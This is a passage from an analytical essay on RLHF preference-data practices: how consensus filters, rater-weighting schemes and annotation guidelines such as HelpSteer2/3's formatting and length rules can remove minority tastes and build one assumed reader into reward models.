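A more elaborate method comes from the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene, who published it in 1979. Their model assumes that each item has one true answer, which nobody can observe, and that each rater has characteristic error rates. In outline, it works as follows:

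1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each true answer.
2. Compare each rater's votes with these guesses to estimate the rater's error rates.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

In the simplest version for preference pairs, each rater picks the true winner with a fixed probability p, and their vote has weight ln(p / (1 − p)). The weight is 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time, 0.85 for one who is right 70% of the time, and 0 for one who is right half the time. One 90% rater therefore outweighs two 70% raters but not three.

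This model is a good way to combine fallible judgments of a fact, because it needs no answer key and can overrule a careless majority. But it has no way to represent taste, so it treats every departure from the estimated truth as an error. MACE, a later method, does the same. It gives each rater a "competence", the probability of giving the true answer, and assumes that the rater otherwise votes without regard to the item.

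Developers knew early that the assumption fits preferences badly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) notes that its comparisons had no clear ground truth, especially when two outputs were similar, and that low agreement made quality control harder for the vendor.

Agreement scores can also be based on little data. According to Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2's raters judged an average of about 75 examples each, and MultiPref's about 225. Suppose a rater would match the consensus 75% of the time in the long run, and the cut-off is 70%. The rater has about a 16% chance of falling below the cut-off through bad luck over 75 pairs, and about a 4% chance over 225.

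### A panel with two tastes

In a hypothetical large panel, 70% of raters prefer lists with headings and 30% prefer plain prose. On half the pairs, one answer contains an error, and everyone tries to vote for the correct answer whatever its layout. On the other half, both answers are correct and differ only in layout. The raters who prefer prose never make a mistake, while those who prefer lists vote the wrong way on one pair in ten.

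The consensus favours the correct answer on the half of the pairs that test correctness and the list on the half that test layout. A careful rater who prefers prose matches the consensus on every correctness pair but no layout pair, for 50% agreement. A careless rater who prefers lists gets some correctness pairs wrong but still reaches 90%. A 70% cut-off therefore removes the careful raters and keeps the careless ones.

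Prose-lovers still score lower than list-lovers when raters are compared with one another instead of with the consensus. They agree with a randomly chosen colleague 65% of the time, compared with 72% for list-lovers. Starting from the majority vote, the Dawid-Skene method estimates that a prose-lover is right half the time and gives that person's votes a weight of 0, even on the correctness pairs, where the prose-lover is never wrong. MACE would put the prose-lover's competence at 0 and the list-lover's at 0.8. On all these measures except agreement with individual colleagues, the prose-lover looks the same as someone who clicks at random.

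A lazy rater can match the consensus more often than a careful one. A rater who always picks the answer with headings, without reading either answer, agrees with the consensus on every layout pair. If the answer with headings is correct in half the correctness pairs, the rater agrees on half of those too. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, that makes 75% agreement, which is enough to stay on the panel.

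| Votes used | Layout votes for the list | Correctness votes for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63% | 93% |
| After removing the prose-lovers | 90% | 90% |

Removing the raters who prefer prose therefore also makes the votes on facts slightly worse. The reward gap in favour of lists rises from 0.53 to 2.2. Training on every remaining vote would not correct this, because none of those votes come from raters who prefer prose.

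The example is deliberately extreme. A careful rater with minority tastes disagrees with the consensus only on pairs where the choice depends on taste, so a 70% cut-off removes that rater only if such pairs exceed 30% of the total. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref, and some of those involved errors. Few people would be in the minority on all the rest, because someone who dislikes lists may share the majority's taste in length. Most careful dissenters would probably agree with the consensus on well over 50% of pairs, but they could still fall below a cut-off as high as Meta's, which required 87% agreement.

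### What consensus filters catch

Raters paid by the task earn more if they hurry, so a developer who removed nobody would pay for many worthless labels. Consensus scores detect random clicking efficiently. Over 75 pairs, a rater choosing at random has less than a one in a thousand chance of matching the consensus at least 70% of the time. The scores cost nothing extra when several people already judge each pair, and they also expose anyone who has misread the scale and votes backwards.

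Consensus scores can also catch raters who paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer, provided the chatbot's choices differ from the panel's. But a capable chatbot may agree with most people most of the time. If many raters use the same one, its choices become the consensus, and raters who judged the responses themselves look unreliable.

Better evidence on real spam comes from Fleisig and colleagues, who looked for datasets that still included known spammers. Of 22 candidates, only two met their requirements. One was DICES-350, in which 123 people judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. The dataset's makers had marked 19 of the people as spammers. The other was a survey in which 207 crowd workers answered 16 questions about their work, and 40 were marked as spammers. Fleisig and colleagues ranked everyone by average kappa, by MACE and by CrowdTruth, a method that penalises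 disagreement less on ambiguous items. They then removed the lowest-ranked people, a few at a time.

On DICES-350, kappa and MACE separated spammers from genuine raters slightly better than removing nobody, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of people. Removing the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% worked best. On the survey, no method beat removing nobody. The filters also generally reduced the variety of answers, and removing more than about 5% of people moved the average answers further from those of the genuine raters.

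The methods failed partly because they were based on the assumption that spam looks random. Most real spammers voted much like everyone else, and those who stood out repeated the same answer unusually often, such as "No" to nearly everything. When Fleisig and colleagues added simulated spammers who voted at random, all three methods detected them fairly well. When the simulated spammers always gave the most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth missed them, because that answer often matches other people's. Both methods would miss the rater who always picks the headed list for the same reason.

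Neither dataset contains preference pairs, and the spam labels may include mistakes. A survey of opinions is an especially hard case for a method designed to find one true answer. The study is still a direct warning against removing large numbers of raters only because they disagree with the others.

There is little evidence on whether such filters improve reward models. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B as a reward model, it scored 73.9% on RewardBench with Anthropic's data and 88.8% with HelpSteer2. Better raters may explain part of the difference, but HelpSteer2 also had newer answers and detailed scores. Anthropic's own reward model scored 86% on the company's test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, while people averaged 75%.

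In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time and with one another 72% of the time. Taking the majority of three votes raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% on the pairs where this was possible, but leaving out the raters who agreed least "did not help".

A developer can also calculate agreement without automatically removing raters who score low. In *VEATIC*, Ren, Ortega and colleagues (2023) had 192 people rate the emotions of characters in videos, and compared each person's ratings with the average of the others'. One person's agreement fell below the threshold, but the researchers kept that person's ratings in case they were a valuable alternative reading.

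### Filters that do not penalise taste

Checks on verifiable items, repeat votes, and weights based on self-consistency offer other ways to judge raters, whether or not they share the majority's taste. The table shows the first two applied to the invented panel.

| Rater | Matches the consensus | Right on verifiable pairs | Repeats own vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful prose-lover | 50% | 100% | 100% |
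| List-lover who errs on one pair in ten | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Rater who always picks headings | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Random clicker | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A developer can score raters only on check questions that have a definite winner, such as a correct sum against a wrong one. With 20 such checks and a pass mark of 16, 0.6% of random clickers would pass, compared with 96% of raters who err one time in ten. A careful rater who favors good prose would always pass, because the checks don't depend on taste. Fleisig and colleagues recommend questions of this kind, along with information such as time spent on the task.

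Someone has to write the checks and make sure each has only one right answer, which is harder than it sounds. Malaysia's independence, for example, can be given two dates. The responses being compared should also share a layout, or the checks will favour raters who like lists. Raters may learn to recognise the checks, and genuine raters sometimes fail them for innocent reasons. A rater who is careful about facts can also pass while being careless about everything else.

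Filtering workers with gold questions alone may not be enough for complicated work. *Cicero* (2018), which describes a system in which crowd workers argue about their answers, found this filtering ineffective because it did not teach workers the rules. The developers switched to a quiz that explained the relevant concepts and gave feedback on each answer, so it trained workers while selecting them.

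Showing raters some pairs twice tests whether they make the same choice both times. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, in a different session if possible and otherwise after at least 20 other items. They estimate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project in which five raters each judge 2,000 items.

But they also say that a reliable score needs at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That adds only about 1% to the work of someone who judges 2,000 items, but it would add 20% to 27% for a typical HelpSteer2 rater, who has 75 examples. Developers who spread the work over a thousand people would have to accept much more extra work than the advertised 5% to 10%, or give fewer people more work each.

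Choosing a cut-off is also difficult. Even raters who are trying contradict themselves. Participants in the memory study repeated 68% of their choices on average, so the average participant would fall below a 70% cut-off. Ghafouri and colleagues found that rater consistency in PluriHarms varied continuously, with no clear gap between consistent and inconsistent raters. Comparing repeat votes also fails to identify raters who are consistently wrong, including the rater who always picks the response with headings.

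**Weights for self-consistency.** Instead of removing raters, a developer can give them less influence. Ghafouri and colleagues propose a reliability score built from up to four tests: whether a rater gives the same answer at a later time, when the wording changes, when the two answers swap places, and across different items that involve the same value. The developer averages the results or takes the lowest, and multiplies the loss from that rater's votes by the score:

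total loss = sum over raters of (reliability × loss on that rater's votes).

The swap test catches a rater who always clicks the answer on the left, which ordinary repeats would miss. If the score comes from repeat votes alone, the careful rater who prefers prose gets a weight of 1, and the rater who prefers lists but makes errors gets 0.82. A rater who clicks at random still gets 0.5, so a developer would do better to correct for chance, as kappa does. The three weights then become 1, 0.64 and 0.

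Weighting needs the same repeats as filtering, plus reworded or reordered items for the other tests, so it costs at least as much. It also gives more weight to raters with strong tastes. A rater who mildly prefers lists, and chooses them 60% of the time, would repeat a vote on layout pairs only 52% of the time. After the correction for chance, that rater would have almost no influence, even though a mild preference is reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who consistently misreads an instruction keeps full weight.

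A score based on self-consistency also favours some opinions over others. In PluriHarms, more consistent raters judged requests to be more harmful, so giving them more weight would make the labels stricter. But demographic, political and psychological traits explained very little of the variation in consistency, so weighting is less likely than a consensus filter to suppress the views of one recognisable group. The analysis included 97 raters and could have missed small effects.

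Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model with these filters or weights, and call the effect on reward models an open question. Their checklist advises developers to review flagged raters by hand before excluding anyone. For a vendor with a thousand raters, that would mean reading some of the flagged votes and asking the raters to explain their choices.

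## Guidelines that settle ambiguity and formatting in advance

Annotation guidelines can prevent disagreement from being recorded at all, whereas removing votes or raters discards disagreement that was recorded. If the guidelines specify which of two reasonable preferences to favor, raters will vote the same way regardless of their own preferences.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the longer of two answers about a necklace and 40% prefer the shorter, and they all find both answers correct, clear and well laid out. The guidelines tell them to choose the shorter answer when two answers are otherwise equal. If every rater follows this rule, the shorter answer gets every vote, even though most raters prefer the longer one. If only 80% follow it and the rest vote for the answer they prefer, the shorter answer still gets 88% of the votes (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) and wins 96% of three-rater majority votes.

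Keeping every vote would not reveal the 60%. Collecting repeat votes would not help either, because a rater who follows a rule will probably follow it again next week. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* calls a response an "artifact" if it comes from a fault in the measuring instrument. A vote cast only to obey a tie-break rule is arguably an artifact, yet it would pass a test of consistency over time. A developer can find out what a rule has removed only by asking some people the same question without the rule.

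### Recording opinions or applying a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of annotating hate speech: descriptive annotation, in which people report what they think, and prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a belief set out in the guidelines. Descriptive data suits a researcher who wants to know how opinions vary, while prescriptive data suits a social network that needs a classifier to apply its content policy consistently.

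The choice between descriptive and prescriptive annotation affects what a disagreement means. In descriptive data, it may be a real difference in belief or a mistake. A disagreement in prescriptive data gives the developer something to fix, because either an annotator has misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap.

Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had all of them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

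| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | none | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | same as the prescriptive group | a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The prescriptive and control groups answered the same question, so the detailed guidelines probably cut disagreement from 27.5% to 6.3%. A short definition had no visible effect. Because the groups were random, annotators in the prescriptive group presumably held views as varied as everyone else's, but someone who saw only their labels would conclude that people hardly disagree about hate speech.

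Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general. They object to datasets whose makers never choose between them, because the resulting labels neither reflect the range of annotators' opinions nor consistently reflect one belief.

Instructions for preference data fall between descriptive and prescriptive. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) is nearly descriptive, since it defines the more helpful answer as the one the rater personally finds more useful. NVIDIA's guidelines are far more prescriptive, though they leave some important terms open to interpretation.

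### The HelpSteer2-Preference rules

Wang and colleagues published the ranking rules for HelpSteer2-Preference with four worked examples. Raters had to consider instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. When criteria conflicted, the higher-ranked one decided. Other rules governed how strong a vote to cast.

| Rule | A user it suits | A user it does not suit |
|---|---|---|
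| Following all the instructions in the request matters most | Someone filling in a form that accepts exactly 100 words | Someone who asks for ten books but would rather have six good ones |
| Correct answers beat incorrect ones, and an incomplete answer counts as less correct | Someone checking what a visa application requires | Someone who wants only the main point |
| Better formatting wins when the user requested no particular format | Someone comparing five laptops, who could use a table | Someone who wants comfort after a bad day and gets headings |
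| The rating tool should display markdown as finished headings, lists and tables | Someone whose chat app does the same | Someone who pastes the answer into a plain-text email and finds it full of asterisks |
| Clearer answers win, including those made clearer by an explanation or introduction | A newcomer to the subject | A specialist who skips introductions |
| The shorter answer wins if the two are tied in every other respect | Someone reading on a phone | A student who learns from extra examples |
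| Major differences in readability and formatting justify a vote of "much better" | Someone searching a long answer for one figure | Someone listening to the answer read aloud |

The correctness rule, which seems the least controversial, also covers completeness. A rater could call the 53-word necklace answer less correct because it leaves out considerations that the 356-word answer lists. The vote would then record a preference for detail as a judgment about accuracy.

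The guidelines rank formatting above clarity, so a tidier layout can beat a paragraph that is easier to understand. They also say that formatting must be appropriate, and a rater could reasonably decide that a simple question calls for plain prose. But their examples of good formatting are an itinerary split by day, an unrequested table and a shell script. No published example shows an answer winning because it has less formatting.

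Under the rules on strength, raters choose "slightly better" when the differences are minor or a matter of personal preference. They choose "much better" for major differences, such as when one answer is correct and the other is incorrect, or when the formatting differs greatly. A messy layout can therefore lead to the same label as a false claim. Because NVIDIA multiplied the training loss by the strength of the label, a pair decided on major formatting differences would count three times as much as one decided on personal preference, however strongly the raters felt.

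In both worked examples where the two answers are acceptable, the longer one wins, even though the tie-break appears to favour short answers. One request is about how photosynthesis works and how light affects it. The winner has numbered stages and bullet points and is about twice as long as the loser, which covers the same topics in three short paragraphs. The model justification cites the winner's style, formatting and additional facts. In the other example, on renewable energy, a 50-word answer beats a 43-word one because it adds a point about moving away from fossil fuels. Raters who learned from these examples would rarely have reached the tie-break.

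### What HelpSteer3-Preference changed

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues put overall helpfulness first and tied the strength of a vote to it. "Much better" now requires a gap of at least two points on the five-point helpfulness scale. Correctness comes next and includes instruction following. Formatting, which used to rank above clarity, is now one of the things that can make an answer clear, although a major difference in formatting still justifies "much better".

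The new guidelines say that both short and long answers can be good and that length should usually not affect the ranking. For ties, however, one passage lets raters express a preference based on length, while another tells them to choose the shorter answer. A rater who likes detail could follow the first rule and vote against a colleague who follows the second. Their disagreement would come from the guidelines, even if both had read them carefully.

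Some of the revised rules describe the assumed user more openly. Raters may assume that users are fluent in English, so an English answer to a Chinese request loses two points for clarity, while a Japanese answer loses four. That assumption suits a bilingual engineer but not someone who reads only Chinese. Raters should also penalise an answer that an average adult would struggle to understand if a much easier one was possible. This rule helps a general reader, but a chemist who asks a brief question may get a simpler answer than they wanted.

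For programming, raters had to check that code contained enough comments and followed established styles. A team that will maintain the code would want this, but an experienced programmer might prefer three bare lines to paste in. Raters used words about length or detail in 38.0% of their reasons for programming votes, compared with 31.3% for general conversation. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction about comments, but the raters and requests also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

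Written guidelines are only part of what raters learn. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments. They base this on a comparison with Translated's raters, who judged the non-English pairs and whose labels cluster around 0. They also suggest that the non-English requests may have been easier, because they came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by April 2023.

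Neither explanation is enough by itself. The programming requests also came from ShareGPT, but their labels cluster around −2 and 2. Scale AI's raters also judged HelpSteer2-Preference, where the labels peak at 0. The revised rules on strength may have contributed, although Translated's raters worked on the same project. Having both vendors judge the same pairs would show how much the vendor affects the labels. A developer who weights labels by strength needs to know this, because one company's training habits could otherwise give its raters' labels more weight.

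### Requests with more than one reading

OpenAI's raters marked about 8% of the requests in InstructGPT's reward-model data as ambiguous, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Guidelines can tell raters to skip such requests, guess what the user meant, or reward an answer that asks for clarification or covers several readings. They can also prevent ambiguity by controlling how people write the requests.

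Skipping a request removes it from the dataset entirely. Lambert lets raters skip a topic they do not know, although the instructions first suggest light research. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines require raters to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. This rule addresses risk, but it also removes ambiguous questions, such as which stock to invest in, where the best answer depends heavily on who is asking.

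OpenAI told raters to value an answer to the question the user meant to ask, even if the user worded it badly. It settled some readings in advance. For example, "football" should not mean American football, and "the president" need not be the US president. OpenAI also warned against inventing context. If a user asks for a polite reply to an email, the model should not claim that the user is free next weekend.

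Guessing works when one reading is much more likely than the others. It works less well for requests like the one to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, where the user might want either an introduction or a command prompt. If the guidelines leave the guess to the raters, their votes can show that both readings are plausible, but that evidence disappears once the developer adds a ruling. Partway through the HelpSteer2 project, Wang and colleagues clarified how raters should judge helpfulness when a request was unclear, one of several changes that together raised agreement.

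OpenAI's instructions also count asking for clarification as helpful when a request is too confusing, and the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 guidelines say that a clarifying question is sometimes the best answer. A user planning an expensive trip may welcome one, while someone who wants a quick draft to edit may find it annoying. The guidelines do not say how unclear a request must be to warrant a question, so raters can still disagree about when one is worth the delay.

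When a prompt is ambiguous, HelpSteer3-Preference raters should generally prefer an answer that addresses the ambiguity. In one HelpSteer2-Preference example, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The correct answer is 5 am the next day, or 4 am when San Francisco is on daylight saving time. An answer that gave both times would serve nearly everyone and be only a few words longer.

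Covering several readings of a question becomes less attractive when each takes a page. The HelpSteer3 guidelines also tell raters not to mark an answer down for ignoring an ambiguity if it follows a natural interpretation. But raters can disagree about which interpretations are natural. An answer that dates Malaysia's independence to 1957 might seem natural to a rater in Kuala Lumpur but incomplete to one in Sabah, which joined later.

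Mercor, a company that supplies raters, avoids much of the ambiguity in its *Example RLHF guidelines* by having raters write the requests themselves. Raters must make the purpose clear, include any necessary context and avoid yes-or-no questions. They know what they meant when they judge answers to their own requests, so misreadings should be rare. But training a model only on such requests gives it little exposure to the vague ones that real users send. Mercor also asks for open-ended requests to encourage detailed answers, which limits how often a short answer could win.

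Another option is to change what raters do. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that even the researchers found it hard to choose consistently between summaries with different faults, and suggests asking people to describe or correct the faults. A developer would then know that one rater objected to a missing fact and another to a clumsy sentence, which a vote would not show.

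### Public rules on length and formatting

Vendors also advise developers on writing style guides. Mercor's undated *Writing great instructions* includes a sample style guide for people who write model answers. Under it, writers should use a polite, professional tone, sparing humour and American spelling. Under the accompanying marking scheme, "colour" or a missing Oxford comma is a minor error. These rules would suit an American office but not a British school. Mercor notes that models pick up the stylistic preferences people introduce through ranking and fine-tuning.

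| Source | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | clear language | not overly long or rambling |
| Lambert | the rater's own preference | the rater's own preference, but no answers that break off |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | better formatting wins if the user requested none | the shorter answer wins a tie |
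| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | more readable formatting generally wins | usually irrelevant, but the shorter answer wins a tie |
| Mercor | paragraphs, with a beginning, middle and end | a balance between thoroughness and brevity |

All of these rules are defensible, but they would not produce the same labels. An answer written in paragraphs could beat a bulleted one under Mercor's rules and lose to it under NVIDIA's. Only Lambert's instructions would leave annotators fully free to express disagreement about layout in their votes.

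Mercor recommends OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, as an outstanding example of a style guide. Publishing such a guide lets users see and criticise the behaviour a developer wants. Raters still need separate instructions on how much layout should affect their vote when one answer is tidier and the other more informative.

### What raters' written reasons reveal

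NVIDIA's raters had to explain their votes, and Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify 6,618 of the explanations. Only 5.9% mentioned what the researchers call stylistic factors. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidance to focus on substance worked.

But "stylistic" here means tone, such as whether an answer is friendly, funny or persuasive. The analysis counted other aspects of style separately. Of the same explanations, 38.0% discussed how well written an answer was, 19.7% how concise it was and 13.5% how well structured it was. The 5.9% supports the conclusion that raters seldom mentioned tone, but not that length and layout rarely affected their votes.

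The sample also left out dissenters' explanations, because Wang and colleagues chose one explanation per pair at random from raters whose vote matched the final label. If three raters voted that a detailed answer was better and a fourth preferred a short one, the explanation could come only from the first three. The researchers also excluded the 7.6% of explanations that did not state a preference. In some of these, raters had written that the answers were equal, although the form did not let them vote that way.

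Two papers report word counts for the same dataset that are hard to reconcile, so neither set is a good basis for judging how much style mattered. The HelpSteer2-Preference paper reports that 4.0% of explanations contained a word about length or detail. The HelpSteer3-Preference paper, using the same list of words, reports 46.5%. For words about coherence, a list that includes "bulleted", "format" and "numbered", the figures are 3.5% and 66.5%.

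Even accurate counts would show only which reasons raters gave. Raters who have just read that correctness outranks formatting have an incentive to cite correctness when explaining their votes. To test whether the guidelines changed the votes, NVIDIA would have needed a second group of raters to judge the same pairs without the guidelines.

### The case for rules

The original HelpSteer2 scores are better evidence that raters can look past length. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.08 between an answer's length and its helpfulness score, compared with 0.20 in the earlier HelpSteer dataset. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.94. This fits the view that careful instructions and checks help raters focus on substance. But the answers also came from stronger models, and the correlation with length could be near zero because some raters favoured long answers and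 others favoured short ones.

Cost is a stronger argument for rules. Röttger and colleagues say that a representative survey of opinion needs dozens or hundreds of annotators for each item, and they cite a study that recruited 641 people for only 15 posts. With the usual three to five votes and no rule, the label may depend on which raters happened to be available. A sensible rule at least helps similar pairs get the same label.

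People can also read and challenge a written rule, but only if it is published. Critics can object to NVIDIA's preference for "better formatting" because NVIDIA printed it, whereas the private tastes of a thousand raters are much harder to examine. Röttger and colleagues also warn that someone must decide which belief to write down and may overlook minority views.

Revising a guideline does not update the labels already collected under it. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when labeling InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A useful answer with a false claim could therefore win under the first instructions and lose under the second, even if the same person judged it both times. Mercor recommends numbering each version of the guidelines and recording which one applied to each task. Otherwise, a developer may treat an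 old vote as a mistake when the rater was following the rules of the time.

Some rules also remove little legitimate disagreement. Telling raters to look up doubtful facts helps them avoid mistakes and still lets them prefer different answers. Telling them to prefer the shorter or better-formatted answer, however, makes a choice on behalf of users. A developer can estimate the effect of such a rule by repeating Röttger and colleagues' experiment on a few hundred preference pairs, with one group of raters following the rule and another choosing the answer they would personally want. If the second group splits on pairs where the first agrees, the rule has hidden a difference in what people want.

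## How the practices add up to one assumed user and one house style

A style guide can tell raters openly to prefer tidy formatting. The finished labels may also favour one kind of reader when no rule mentions a reader at all. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Raters who see only a request must imagine who is asking and where that person will read the answer.
2. Developers do not record what the raters imagined.
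3. The votes that developers remove come more often from raters who imagined a less common reader.
4. The reward model therefore learns what suits the most commonly imagined reader as if it were quality in general.

### One question, three readers

Suppose someone asks how to descale a kettle. One answer has a heading and six numbered steps with the key words in bold. The other describes the same method in three plain sentences. In a chat window, the list is easier to follow while standing at the sink. The sentences are better for someone listening to a voice assistant, which would read out the numbers and perhaps the formatting symbols too. They are also better for someone whose program displays plain text, where the bold words would appear between asterisks.

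Five careful raters judge the pair. Three imagine a chat user and vote −2 for the list. One imagines a voice listener, another imagines the plain-text program, and both vote 2 for the sentences.

| Reader the rater pictures | Majority vote, or keeping the three closest votes | Removing frequent dissenters | A rule that better formatting wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user (three raters) | votes decide the label | raters stay | votes for the list |
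| Voice listener | vote has no effect | rater goes | votes for the list |
| Plain-text user | vote has no effect | rater goes | votes for the list |

Each time, the label is "the list is better", with no note that this holds only for a chat window. If the developer had paid for three votes, and one had come from the rater who pictured a voice listener, the filter would have dropped the pair, and the reward model would have learned nothing about voice from it.

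Raters' assumptions about where answers will be read can distort the labels even without filtering. Suppose 80% of raters picture a chat window, but only half of the real users read their answers in one. Even if the developer keeps every vote, 80% of the labels will favour the list. Requiring three raters to agree raises that to 98.5%.

### What changes when raters know the reader

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, treat the rater's task as a guess about intent. A user's request only partly expresses their intent, so the rater infers one and votes for the answer that serves it. Pitis and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it would apply in all conceivable circumstances. Many preference votes are not basic; for example, the better answer to a medical question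 may depend on whether a doctor is asking.

To test whether models notice such differences, they had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference. In one, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An answer about nutrition and history suits a nutrition class, and an answer about sales suits a business competition. In a small check, people agreed with the intended preference at least 95% of the time. The examples show that context can reverse a preference, but not how often it does, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote them to produce reversals.

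Malaviya and colleagues started from requests in existing test sets. Telling human raters about the user raised their agreement by only 3 to 5 percentage points. The researchers also recorded which model won with human raters and with AI judges, which are language models that compare answers in place of people. The table gives each model's share of wins, and the rest are ties. The answers being compared were the same with and without context about the user.

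| Models compared | People, no context | People, with context | AI judges, no context | AI judges, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40–49 | 41–51 | 39–53 | 54–46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 59–38 | 46–36 | 47–47 | 45–55 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 39–54 | 37–50 | 55–39 | 47–53 |

The AI judges' favourite changed in all three comparisons, one of which had been nearly tied, while the people's favourite never changed. When the models also received the context, the people's favourite changed in two comparisons, but the answers had changed too. For people, the average effect of knowing who the reader was seems modest. But totals can hide reversals, because a context may help a model on one request and hurt it on another.

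*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences. In this study, AI judges compared answers to programming problems on behalf of four invented users. On the original problems, the answers stayed the same and only the user changed. The judges preferred GPT-5.1 to the smaller GPT-OSS-20B 3% of the time when judging for a beginner and 91% of the time when judging for an advanced developer. GPT-5.1 tended to give concise solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its code like a tutor.

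That swing was as large as it was partly because each user's description included the qualities that user valued. Six graduate students judged a few of the original problems in the same way and agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time, though this was on other pairs of models.

Raters who judge answers to their own requests, such as Arena users and the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, don't have to imagine what another user would want. But a model trained on their votes will still fit people like them.

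### What a vote leaves out

MultiPref and the HelpSteer datasets do not record which reader each rater had in mind when voting. Using expert raters does not solve this problem. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a judgment of a program's efficiency can depend on the inputs the expert expects and on whether the worst case matters. A vote for one program does not reveal which inputs the expert had in mind.

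Developers could sometimes infer afterwards which reader a rater had in mind. Pitis and colleagues invented five users, had GPT-4 Turbo choose the answers each would prefer, and then had it write a profile of each user from some of those choices. A reward model matched the users' other choices 53% of the time with no profile, 64% with a profile based on two choices, 76% with one based on 32, and 80% with the true profile. Real raters would be harder to profile, since they may picture a different reader for each request. The method also requires a record of how each rater voted.

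A vote also hides whether raters saw the answers differently or wanted different things. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked seven people about 23 pairs of answers, most of them chosen because AI judges had split over them. On the contested pairs, the people agreed 92.8% of the time about particular qualities, such as which answer was more specific, but only 57.6% of the time about which was better. One would expect that pattern if raters had different readers in mind or different tastes.

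MultiPref's ratings are weaker evidence against this than they first appear. Its raters compared answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as overall. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a rater would prefer an answer overall whenever it was at least as good as the other on all three criteria and better on at least one. The predictions were wrong in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when they used the rater's own scores, but in 28.8% when they used the average of the other three raters' scores. However, whether an answer is helpful depends on who needs the help, so judging it "helpful" is close to giving a verdict, whereas "more specific" describes the text. Raters may also give higher scores on everything to an answer they already like.

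### Whose votes the filters remove

To test the third step directly, researchers would have to ask raters whom they pictured and compare the votes a filter removed with those it kept. Wang and colleagues report how many HelpSteer pairs they dropped, but neither they nor Zhang and colleagues make this comparison. For these datasets, the claim rests on reasoning and indirect evidence.

In a large panel, majority voting discards the votes on the losing side. The more the imagined reader affects how raters vote, the more those discarded votes come from particular raters. Suppose 80% of raters picture a chat user and 20% picture someone else. If the first group votes for the list 90% of the time and the second group 20% of the time, the second group casts two-thirds of the losing votes. If the figures are 55% and 50%, it casts 22% of them, barely more than its 20% share of the panel. Malaviya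 and colleagues' modest result with people suggests that many ordinary requests may be closer to the second case.

The closest measurement comes from other kinds of labelling. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, compared each annotator's labels with the majority's in data on hate speech, sentiment and emotion. For sentiment, around a third of the 1,481 annotators had very low agreement with the majority. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black annotators 0.37. This difference was statistically significant, while those by gender and political affiliation were not. The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviation about 0.26), and some of the annotators who disagreed most may have been careless.

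*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a survey of such research, argues that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, white and male perspective. This claim is much stronger than Prabhakaran and colleagues' figures support, and the survey's examples are mainly judgments of toxicity and safety.

*BenchPreS* (2026) describes a filter that removed disagreement about formatting. Three annotators decided whether a chatbot should apply a user's stored preference in a particular situation, and the dataset kept only the cases where all three agreed. The excluded cases included distinctive formatting styles in formal communication, which some annotators might find more readable and others inappropriate. Like the kettle raters, these annotators disagreed about what suited the setting. However, the labels were for testing models, and the paper mentions formatting as an example without counting such cases.

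HelpSteer2's public release also left out the samples with the highest disagreement, until Zhang and colleagues restored them. Verbosity and format were common causes of disagreement in their sample of diverging pairs, so the filter probably removed many disagreements over style. We still can't tell from this which side's raters had an unusual reader in mind.

A rater could also be excluded from a panel for declaring ties unusually often or unusually rarely, even if they pictured the same reader as the other raters. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people compare answers and excluded one who agreed less with the other five (0.49) than they did with one another (0.56). Among the remaining five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice.

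### What the reward model treats as quality

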